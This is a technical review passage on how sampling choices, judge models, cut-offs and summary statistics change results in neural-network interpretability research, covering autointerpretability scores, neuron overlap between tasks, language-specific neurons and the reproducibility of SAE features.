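Error bars in two papers can measure different things. Under a conference checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), researchers should state which source of variation an error bar captures and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Chanin's five reseeds capture the randomness in running a metric, his three training seeds capture the randomness in training, and Miller's formulas capture the variation from the choice of questions. Researchers who claim that one SAE architecture is better than another have to account for all three sources.

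When a benchmark uses a language model as a judge, the choice of judge and prompt adds another source of variation to the scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring these choices made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications, on safety and on political ideology. More data made the problem worse, because the confidence intervals shrank around an estimate that still depended on one judge. The CV of 0.5% for autointerp may be too low for the same reason, since it doesn't include variation between judges, and other choices in such pipelines also matter.

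Comparing many units or benchmarks also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Five benchmarks form ten pairs, and if none of the effects truly differ, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered calculations to any number of models and adds a correction for multiple comparisons. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates such comparisons.

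Selecting a winner after seeing the test scores has a similar effect. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes an example from the study on which sae-probes is based. SAEs first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when the researchers picked the method with the higher test AUC on each one. When they chose the method on separate validation data instead, they could no longer reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance.

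## How does the sample of inputs decide which features look interpretable?

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) showed that this method can give a different interpretation for each collection of texts.

### One neuron with three meanings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, puts a special token before each sentence. Researchers often use that token's final activations, a vector of 768 numbers, to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues called each position in this vector a neuron. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of online novels. For each neuron they examined, they listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

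On Quora, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking an object out of something, such as a business card from a pocket. Each list suggests a clear meaning, and a reader who saw only one list would have no reason to doubt it.

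To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top-activating or randomly chosen sentences. Some of the top-activating sets came from random directions in the 768-dimensional space instead of neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 80% | 8% |
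| Random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a pattern in the top sentences is poor evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. The first is that each collection covers a narrow slice of English. A simple classifier could tell from the vectors which collection most sentences came from, so a neuron's top sentences lie in different regions of the space for different collections. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning. The third is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another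 found 1.6.

Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, the researchers split the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single collection, 23–30% of neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% showed the same trend in all four collections, but that is still about 25 times as many as expected if the trends in the four were unrelated.

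The full analysis used randomly chosen neurons and one vector per sentence from BERT's last layer. Neurons selected for their effect on a particular fact may be more consistent. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) later used "illusion" for a different problem, involving simplified versions of a model. Researchers have since found both stable and unstable SAE features, but they now usually have a language model read the texts.

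### How an autointerpretability pipeline works

Nobody can read the texts that most strongly activate each of 65,000 features, so an autointerpretability pipeline automates the work in three steps. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical version.

1. Collect activating texts. The researcher runs the model on 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens, records the feature's activation on every token and rescales the values to between 0 and 10.
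2. Write a description. GPT-4 receives five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and suggests what the feature responds to.
3. Score the description. GPT-3.5 receives the description and ten other fragments, of which five are highly activating and five are random. It predicts the activation on each token, and the correlation between the predicted and real values is the autointerpretability score.

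In other versions, the scorer judges only whether the feature is active. *C²R* (2026), a paper on SAE training, takes 128 features per SAE, describes each one from 15 texts and has GPT-5-mini judge 15 unseen texts. Scores from GPT-5 correlated with those from GPT-5-mini at 0.81 to 0.94. This supports the choice of judge, but it doesn't measure how much the scores depend on the choice of texts.

Scoring on unseen texts penalises a description that fits only the five texts it was based on. But if the unseen texts come from the same corpus, a description that fits only that corpus can still score well. For neuron 221, "questions about the meaning of songs" might score well on Quora and "events with a date" on Wikipedia.

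### Top activations or the whole range

The choice of texts within a corpus also matters. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 fragments about the law. It activates at 8 to 10 on the 50 fragments that report a verdict, and at 2 to 7 on the other 950. The top 20 fragments all report verdicts, so a description based on them would be "court verdicts". This is almost perfect for other fragments from the top of the range, but it covers only 5% of the fragments that activate the feature. A random sample of the 1,000 would probably lead to "legal proceedings", which covers them all but doesn't show where the feature is most active.

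*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches on an SAE with about 131,000 features. Descriptions scored significantly higher when the examples came from the whole range of activations, or in fixed numbers from several bands of it, than when they came only from the highest activations. The number of examples mattered less. The average detection score, which measures how well a description separates activating texts from others, was 0.71 with 10 examples, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60.

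A description's score depends partly on the texts used for scoring, so the highest-scoring description isn't necessarily the best. Scoring on texts from the feature's whole activation range favours broad descriptions, while scoring only on the top-activating texts hardly penalises narrow ones. (Mixing top-activating and random texts has its own bias, described in the section on density.) Two papers that sample differently may therefore report different scores for the same feature.

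### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

The most detailed measurements of these effects come from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B. In each experiment, they aimed for about 250 features and varied one factor.

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | the Pile (the SAEs' training corpus), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
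| Draw | five random selections of 10 texts from the feature's top 100 |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini as the author of the description |
| Paraphrase | the original description and three rewordings |
| Architecture | three types of SAE |

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, on four metrics:

- Simulation is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
- Detection is the AUC for telling ten activating texts from ten random ones.
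- Fuzzing is the AUC for telling whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
- Purity measures whether the texts with the highest activations are the ones that express the described concept. It is the average precision when activation ranks the texts.

They measured stability in two ways. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

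The variance between features reflects stable differences in their scores. The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when, for example, only the draw changes. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score, 0.5 if the two variances are equal, and 0 if features have no stable differences. Values below 0.5 are usually considered poor, and values of 0.75 or higher are considered good.

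Top-k lift measures whether the same features score highest in two conditions. It is the Jaccard overlap between the two top-k sets, divided by the overlap expected by chance, which is k/(2N − k) for N features. With N = 200 and k = 10, the chance overlap is 10/390 = 0.026. If the two sets share nine features, the overlap is 9/11 and the lift is 32. If they share only one, the overlap is 1/19 and the lift is still about 2, even though nine of the ten features changed.

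The ICCs were as follows, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

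Changing the texts made the scores unreliable on every metric, while rewording a description made little difference except in fuzzing. For detection, the top-ten lists from two paraphrases shared about nine features (lifts of 43 and 44), while those from two draws of texts shared about one on Pythia and fewer on Apertus (lifts of 2.1 and 1.0).

The average detection score does not show this. Over the five draws, it stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 on Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus. Averages over many features can be stable even if the individual scores are very noisy. The standard deviation of 0.004 that Chanin found for autointerp was also for an average, over 1,000 features. If the features' errors are independent, the standard deviation for a single feature could be about 0.13.

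The descriptions don't reveal the problem either. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and expressions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The variation in scores must therefore come mostly from the texts used for scoring.

### How much depends on the SAE?

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance came from each of the five sources. SAE architecture accounted for 0–3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it was 15%. (The main text gives somewhat different figures, such as a peak of 11%.) The draw was the largest source for simulation and purity, at 47–63%, and the corpus was the largest for detection, at 60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus. They conclude that the pipeline influences the scores more than the architecture does.

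The published shares for the five sources add up to about 100%, so they leave out the differences between features. An architecture share of 2% is 2% of the variance from these five sources and doesn't show how the effect of architecture compares with the normal spread of scores within one SAE.

The paper also compares architectures directly. On Pythia, the mean simulation score was 0.60 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.76 for a standard one, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, but the two hardly differed on fuzzing. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE had the lowest mean on simulation (0.51, against 0.68 and 0.64) and the highest on detection (0.70, against 0.62 for both others). The paper calls all the Apertus differences small, but its means and standard deviations imply a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations in detection. Architecture can therefore affect the scores, though which SAE looks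 best depends on the metric.

### Shifts that affect every feature

The draw experiment has a peculiarity that changes how its ICCs should be read. These are the mean simulation scores:

| Draw | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If the draws were independent for each feature, averages over 159 or more features should differ by only a few hundredths. They differ by more than half a point, and the order is the same for two unrelated models. Purity shifts similarly, with the same order on both models, but detection and fuzzing don't. Something about each draw must have affected most features in the same way. One possible cause is a fixed random seed that picked texts at the same ranks in every feature's top 100. This would fit the pattern, because simulation and purity use activation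 sizes and the other two metrics don't.

For draws, Van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way ICC, which counts a shift common to all features as variance within features. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this version "invalid and misleading" when such shifts are present. They recommend reporting both the absolute-agreement ICC, which counts the shift as error, and the consistency ICC, which ignores it.

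The published means and standard deviations imply a consistency ICC for simulation of roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The shift therefore explains why the published values are negative, which van der Ben and colleagues interpret as rankings less consistent than chance, but reliability remains poor even without the shift.

### Noisy scores or similar features?

A low ICC can also arise because the features' true scores are similar. Suppose the noise within features has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC is 0.80. It falls to 0.50 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and to 0.20 if they have one of 0.05, although the measurement is equally precise in all three cases. Medical researchers face the same issue. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that a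 study can raise its ICC by recruiting participants who differ more in age.

This affects the comparison between explainers and paraphrases. For simulation on Pythia, a new explainer changed a typical score by about as much as a new wording did, although the ICCs (0.57 for explainers and 0.86 for paraphrases) suggest that the choice of explainer matters much more. The ICCs differ because scores were more spread out in the paraphrase experiment, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 instead of 0.18. Combining these figures with the ICCs gives a within-feature standard deviation of about 0.12 in both experiments.

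How much the draw of texts matters depends on the metric. For simulation on Pythia, within-feature noise had a standard deviation of about 0.25, even after removing the common shift. This is large, and may result from using very few texts. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for each token, but under the prompt it prints, the scorer gives one number per text. If the scorer was given the same 20 texts as in detection, the correlation for a useless description would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 by chance alone.

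Detection, by contrast, uses yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten random texts, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation across features was also about 0.05 in the draw experiment, so most features differed by only an answer or two, and many must have had identical scores. The low ICC and lift may mean that 20 texts are too few to separate these features. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so there is little to rank.

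Van der Ben and colleagues report the standard deviations needed for these calculations, but they don't separate the two explanations, and their variance shares can't do so because they omit the differences between features. Under either explanation, a selection of the ten most interpretable features won't replicate. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because more scoring texts reduce the noise but can't create differences between equally interpretable features.

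### Noise or specialisation?

Changing the corpus may reveal something real about a feature. A feature that responds to programming comments should score differently on GitHub code and on Wikipedia, and both scores would be correct. The descriptions of one Pythia feature were about bacteria and disease on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, but about computer viruses on GitHub. Its simulation scores were fairly stable, between 0.69 and 0.88. The feature may represent a broad concept of infection that each corpus shows only in part.

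Van der Ben and colleagues therefore point to the comparison between the Pile and C4. Both are largely general text, so a specialised feature should behave similarly on both, and any remaining instability should be noise. They report a poor ICC for this pair too, although the mean simulation scores on Pythia are close (0.705 and 0.674).

This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Both corpora are labelled "general web text", but the Pile also contains scientific papers and source code. The paper's text gives a top-ten lift of 0.68 for the pair on both models, but its table lists averages over all pairs of corpora, which are 0.68 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the figure for the Pile and C4 alone is unclear. Comparing two separate samples from the Pile would be a cleaner test, because any change in a feature's score would then come from the sample. The draw experiment is close to this,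 and its simulation ICCs are as low as those for different corpora. Sampling noise could therefore explain most of the corpus effect on that metric, though specialisation may still explain some of it.

A stable score doesn't prove that the meaning is stable, either. One Apertus feature had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82 on all four corpora. Its Pile description was about headings, its C4 description about physical properties of objects, its Wikipedia description about attributed statements and its GitHub description about assembly code. These may be aspects of one concept that none of the descriptions captures, or they may be a modern case of the BERT illusion. The scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because each description was tested only on texts from its own corpus. A direct test would score each description on the other corpora, such as the Wikipedia description on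 GitHub code.

### Using published scores and picking features

Two published autointerpretability scores are comparable only if the pipelines match in their corpus, sampling rule, metric, explainer and scorer. On Pythia, the mean simulation score varied by 0.65 between draws of texts, about four times the largest difference between SAE types. A new SAE could therefore appear better than an older one just because its paper used a different selection of texts.

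Comparisons within one study are safer, since a shift that affects all features equally cancels out when every SAE goes through the same pipeline. Averaging over many features also reduces the noise, but it doesn't remove it. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across features, two SAEs with 128 sampled features each would have to differ by about 0.025 for the difference to be significant. With samples of that size, the absence of a significant difference, such as *C²R* reports between SAEs trained with and without its method, can't exclude a smaller one. Repeating the comparison on several draws and corpora shows whether the order of the SAEs holds. (The stability check and reporting checklist that van der Ben and colleagues propose come up in a later section.)

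Picking individual features is riskier. With an ICC of 0.12, a feature that scores 0.50 above the average in one draw should score only about 0.06 above it in the next. Averaging over m draws raises the reliability to m × ICC/(1 + (m − 1) × ICC), which is 0.41 for five draws and 0.75 for 22. It is probably more efficient to make a shortlist from one draw and then score those features on many new texts. The texts should come from several corpora and cover the whole range of activations, so that they also help identify descriptions that are too narrow.

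## How do thresholds decide how many neurons two tasks share?

Researchers who have selected neurons or features for two tasks often go on to count how many the tasks have in common. They read a large overlap as a sign of a shared mechanism and a small one as a sign of specialisation. The count depends on up to three cut-offs:

- when a neuron counts as active on an input, for example when its activation is above zero;
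- how many top-ranked neurons a task receives, for example the top 1%;
- how similar two features must be to count as the same one, which matters when they come from separately trained networks.

Moving a cut-off changes the overlap even if the model and the rankings stay the same. Suppose ten neurons rank in the order 1 to 10 for task A and in the order 2, 5, 1, 7, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 for task B. The Jaccard overlap is 0 for the top neuron, 0.50 for the top three, 0.67 for the top five and 1 for all ten.

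### The overlap of two random sets

Some overlap arises by chance. Suppose each task receives a random fraction p of N neurons. A neuron is in both sets with probability p², so the sets share about p²N neurons. Their union has about pN + pN − p²N neurons. Dividing the first by the second gives

Jaccard overlap by chance = p²/(2p − p²) = p/(2 − p).

Researchers sometimes divide the number of shared neurons by the size of one task's set instead, which gives p on average by chance, or by the total number of neurons, which gives p².

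| Neurons per task | Jaccard overlap | Share of one set | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 25% | 40% | 16% |

A Jaccard overlap of 5% is therefore about a hundred times chance when each set holds 0.1% of the neurons, about equal to chance at 10%, and far below chance at 40%. If the sets hold different fractions p and q, the chance value is pq/(p + q − pq), and the overlap can't reach 1 because it is at most the size of the smaller set divided by that of the larger.

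The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be in a set. But some neurons have large activations on almost any text, so ranking by activation puts them near the top for every task. Two tasks with nothing particular in common will then overlap by more than p/(2 − p), so an overlap above this value is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Three readings of one percentage

The choice of denominator matters in *SelectInfer*, where Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) describe a system for running language models on devices with little memory. The system loads only some of the feed-forward neurons. The design assumes that a model has general neurons, which every task uses, and task-specific ones. To test this, the researchers ran Llama 3.2 3B on question answering (PIQA), summarisation (CNN/DailyMail) and translation from German (WMT16). They ranked the neurons in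 each layer by absolute activation, took the top 40% and averaged the overlap between tasks over layers.

| Sets compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two tasks, 100 prompts each | 68–72% |
| All three tasks | about 60% |
| Groups of ten prompts from one task | 58.6% (PIQA) to 69.5% (CNN/DailyMail) |
| Two tasks, in a second comparison | 24–26% |

Kabakibo and colleagues take the first two rows as evidence for general neurons, and the last row as evidence for task-specific ones because its overlap is far below that within a task. But they don't define overlap in the text, and the meaning of 24–26% depends on the definition.

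| Definition of overlap | Chance | What 24–26% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 25% | the tasks' neurons are unrelated |
| Share of one task's set | 40% | the tasks tend to use different neurons |
| Share of all neurons | 16% | the tasks share more neurons than chance predicts |

Only the second reading supports the claim of specialisation. Under the third, two tasks share 60–65% of their selected neurons, about the same as the overlap reported within a task.

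The other figures don't show which definition is right. The first and last rows seem to describe the same comparison, the top 40% for each task, yet the results differ by a factor of almost three. If 68–72% is a share of one task's set, it equals 27–29% of all neurons, which is close to the last row but doesn't match it. The second comparison may instead have left out the general neurons, in which case the selection would partly explain a low overlap. Without the definition, the 24–26% is not evidence for or against specialisation.

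Differences in the number of prompts are also a problem. If the first three rows use the same definition, two groups of PIQA prompts share fewer neurons with each other than PIQA shares with translation, probably because ten prompts give a noisier ranking than a hundred. A comparison of overlap within and between tasks needs the same number of prompts for both.

The system's performance doesn't settle the question. Kabakibo and colleagues combined an earlier method, CoreInfer, with either their selected neurons or randomly chosen ones, loading 70% in both cases. On SQuADv2, a reading test, Llama 3.2 3B answered 11.6% of questions exactly with the selected neurons and 0.26% with the random ones. The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones. To show that they are specific to question answering, the researchers would have to test the model on the same questions with neurons selected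 for translation.

### One result at four cut-offs

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled study of specialisation, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They asked whether language models divide their work as the human brain does, with separate systems for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They collected 46 tasks from these four domains and tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

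Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". To estimate how much each neuron contributes to the right answer, Han and colleagues multiplied the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the model's preference for that answer. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimates (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model), then computed the Jaccard overlap between the sets for every pair of tasks.

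They then repeated the analysis at three other cut-offs. The last column, which is not in their table, is the chance value from the formula above.

| Neurons per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

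Tasks from the same domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains at all four cut-offs. Han and colleagues tested this difference by shuffling the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times and recomputing it each time, which gave p < 0.0001 at every cut-off. Shuffling the labels leaves the overlaps unchanged, so neurons that rank highly on every task don't affect the test. However, the test can't separate the effect of a shared domain from that of a shared format, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues also controlled for the similarity of the prompts' wording and meaning. The effect of domain was smaller under the strictest control but remained significant.

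The cut-off changes the size of the effect much more than its direction. The paper's headline difference is more than fourfold at the 0.1% cut-off, but the ratio is only 1.4 at 5%. Han and colleagues note that large sets overlap more by chance, but correcting both overlaps at 5% for this, with (J − c)/(1 − c), raises the ratio only to 1.5. Most of the decline must therefore come from neurons further down the rankings that contribute to tasks in several domains.

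Ratios from different cut-offs are therefore not comparable. GPT-2, an old, small model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, has a ratio of 2.67 at 0.1%. The six capable models have a much higher ratio at that cut-off but a lower one at 1%. A reader who took GPT-2's 0.1% figure from one paper and the capable models' 1% figure from another could conclude that GPT-2 is more modular.

The claim that the domains use "largely distinct" neurons also needs qualifying. If two tasks have 2,000 neurons each, they share about 457 when they come from the same domain (12.9% overlap) and about 117 when they come from different domains (3.0% overlap), while two random sets would be expected to share 2. Tasks from different domains therefore share far more neurons than random sets do, and even tasks from the same domain differ in more than three-quarters of theirs.

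Han and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect performance. They replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the altered prompt and measured how much accuracy fell on another task. The results for Qwen2.5-32B at the four cut-offs were as follows.

| Neurons replaced | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 |
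| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 |

This supports the result on overlap and depends on the cut-off in the same way. The size of the loss also depends on how it is averaged. For the same model at 0.1%, another table in the paper gives a loss within domains of 24.0 points instead of 18.3. The lower figure matches an average that weights each domain equally. The higher one appears to be an average over pairs of tasks, which gives most of the weight to formal reasoning because it has 20 of the 46 tasks. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy loss across the six models was not significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15 in the two directions tested).

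### Components and neurons

Researchers also choose the size of the unit, which can matter more than the percentage of units they select. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits made of whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) with circuits made of single neurons. The comparison covers five models of up to four billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions.

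Their procedure has two cut-offs. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they select the K% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consists of the units selected in at least P% of examples. They score the units with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method from the MIB results, and with relevance patching (RelP), which modifies how the gradient passes through the network. The table gives their EAP-IG results, and its last two rows are for K = 10% and P = 50%.

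| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Mean Jaccard overlap between tasks | 0.36 to 0.80 (for K of 5% or more) | at most 0.12 |
| Share of one example's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when the researchers disable its own circuit, minus the average loss when they disable another task's circuit. Li and Subramani conclude that component circuits are consistent across examples but not specific to a task, and that the reverse is true of neuron circuits.

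The high overlap between component circuits comes largely from the kind of component selected. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit at K = 10% and P = 50% consists of 24 of the model's 26 feed-forward blocks. The other tasks' circuits have 23 components on average, and more than 90% of these are feed-forward blocks. The addition circuit shares an average of 20 components with each of the other circuits, an overlap of about 0.74. Two random sets of this size drawn from all 234 components would have an overlap of about 0.05. But random sets with the same numbers of feed-forward blocks and attention heads would reach about 0.7, since two sets that each contain most of the 26 blocks must overlap heavily.

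The result therefore mostly reflects that feed-forward blocks score higher than attention heads, probably because one block combines thousands of neurons. It is weak evidence of whether two tasks need the same blocks. The specificity gap has a similar weakness in this model, because disabling 24 of 26 feed-forward blocks would ruin performance on almost any task.

The scoring method also affects the overlap. With EAP-IG, the overlap between component circuits is fairly stable as P increases. With RelP, it falls from about 0.38 at P = 50% to nearly zero at P = 100%, so a researcher who used RelP and the strictest cut-off would report that the tasks have almost nothing in common. The EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task have a mean overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

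For neurons, the Jaccard overlap is low partly because the sets differ in size. Keeping every neuron above a consensus threshold produces larger sets for some tasks than for others. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for questions about the colour of an object has 6,874 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits have 1,234 on average. Even if the larger circuit contained every neuron of a smaller one of average size, the overlap would be only 0.18. The actual overlap is about 0.025, or 200 shared neurons, which is 16% of the smaller set. Random sets of these sizes would share only 35 neurons, so it is correct to describe the overlap either as almost none or as about six times what chance would produce.

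Unequal sizes could distort the specificity gap too. Disabling the colour circuit might hurt the colour task more than disabling other circuits does simply because it removes over five times as many neurons as they do on average. Addition is stronger evidence of specificity because its circuit in Gemma 2 2B is small, with 851 neurons compared with an average of 2,438 for the others. Disabling it eliminated the model's accuracy on addition, while disabling the larger circuits of other tasks reduced that accuracy by less than a third. By contrast, disabling the IOI neuron circuit didn't reduce performance on IOI at all.

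Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with SAE features as the units. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits but nearly the same specificity gap (28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7%). So the choice of unit can change the count of shared units tenfold while hardly changing the effect of disabling them.

### Which languages, and how active?

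In the studies discussed so far, a neuron's score for one task doesn't depend on which other tasks the researchers included. With methods for finding language-specific neurons, which are active mainly on text in one language, the score often does depend on which other languages are included. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) examines a common method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which has three steps.

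1. For each language, measure how often the neuron's activation is above zero.
2. Divide each of these rates by their sum over all languages, which gives a share P for each language.
3. Compute the entropy, −Σ P ln P. It is low when a few languages account for most of the sum, and the neurons with the lowest values count as language-specific.

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of sentences in both Hindi and Marathi, but on only 2% of sentences in English and French. Hindi and Marathi use the same script, so the neuron may be responding to the script.

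| Languages compared | Shares | LAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, English, French | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Hindi, Marathi, English | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.77 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the same neuron is specific to Hindi in the first comparison and not language-specific in the second. Two papers that use different sets of languages can therefore report different numbers of Hindi neurons in the same model, and different numbers that it also uses for other languages.

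The threshold of zero in step 1 is also a problem because many current models use activation functions that can return small negative values, and Mondal and colleagues point out that these values can carry information too. A neuron with a constant activation of 0.01 counts as active on every sentence, while one with a constant activation of −0.01 never counts as active, although both contribute about equally little to the layer's output.

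Mondal and colleagues propose instead to count how often a neuron exceeds the 90th percentile of activations. This avoids both the comparison with other languages and the threshold of zero, but the result depends on which activations define the percentile. Their formula uses the neuron's own activations in the same language, so every neuron would exceed its threshold about 10% of the time and the ranking would be meaningless. Their description refers to the overall distribution of activations, which would work, but a replication would need to know which neurons and texts that distribution covers.

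The percentile and LAPE methods select largely different neurons, and the choice between them affects later conclusions. Mondal and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on XQuAD, a set of reading questions, in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese. They argue that zero isn't a true "off" value, since setting language-specific neurons to zero did not significantly harm task performance. That holds for the neurons selected by the percentile method, where exact-match scores changed by between −5 and +1 points. But with the LAPE neurons, the score fell by 9 to 33 points in all six combinations of model and language. Their main finding, that changing these neurons doesn't reliably improve performance in the target language, is better supported because it holds for both selections.

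### When do two features count as the same?

Neurons in one model have fixed positions, so it is easy to tell whether two tasks selected the same neuron, but features from two SAEs have no such correspondence. To check whether a new random seed gives the same features, researchers must first pair features across the two SAEs, usually by maximising the total cosine similarity between the directions in each pair. They can then summarise the similarities in different ways.

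Two summary measures have led to opposite conclusions about whether SAE features are reproducible. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between seeds. This suggests that an SAE's features depend mostly on its seed. Song and colleagues (2026) reported a mean similarity of about 0.80 for SAEs trained on a language model's activations, which suggests that the features are mostly reproducible, and argued that high consistency is achievable.

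The same list of similarities can produce a low shared fraction and a high mean similarity. Suppose 30% of one SAE's features have an exact match in the other SAE, with a similarity of 1.00, and the remaining 70% have a similarity of 0.69. If a feature counts as shared when its similarity is above 0.7, then 30% are shared, but the mean similarity is 0.30 × 1.00 + 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.78. Lowering the cut-off to 0.68 would raise the shared fraction to 100%.

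This example shows that the figures don't have to conflict, but it is an extreme case. If 30% of the similarities are above 0.7, the mean can't be higher than 0.30 × 1.00 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79, and it approaches that only if nearly all the other features are just below the cut-off. A more realistic list, with 30% of features averaging 0.90 and the rest spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.7, might have a mean of 0.55. The choice of summary probably explains part of the disagreement, and the rest must come from differences between the SAEs or in the matching.

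Chance explains almost none of the similarity. In Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space, a random direction's best match among 131,000 other random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.07.

Several real differences remain. The 30% figure is for a very large SAE, and a large dictionary can split the same concept into narrower features in more ways, so two seeds may be less likely to split it the same way. The findings on architecture also differ. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each input, depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues obtained their 0.80 with TopK SAEs and attribute this to choosing a suitable architecture. A mean and a count above a cut-off can rank two architectures differently, so resolving this would require both summaries for both groups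 of SAEs.

The number of shared features also depends on the matching criterion. An SAE has one set of directions for computing how active each feature is (the encoder) and another for rebuilding the model's activations (the decoder). Two features can have nearly the same decoder direction but be active on different inputs. A study that compares only decoder directions would count them as the same feature, while one that also requires the encoder directions to match would not.

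### Plotting the overlap against the cut-off

The remedy for all three cut-offs is to report a curve instead of a single value. For neurons shared between tasks, the horizontal axis is the fraction of neurons each task receives, from perhaps 0.05% to 40% on a logarithmic scale. Three curves belong on the plot:

- the overlap between tasks;
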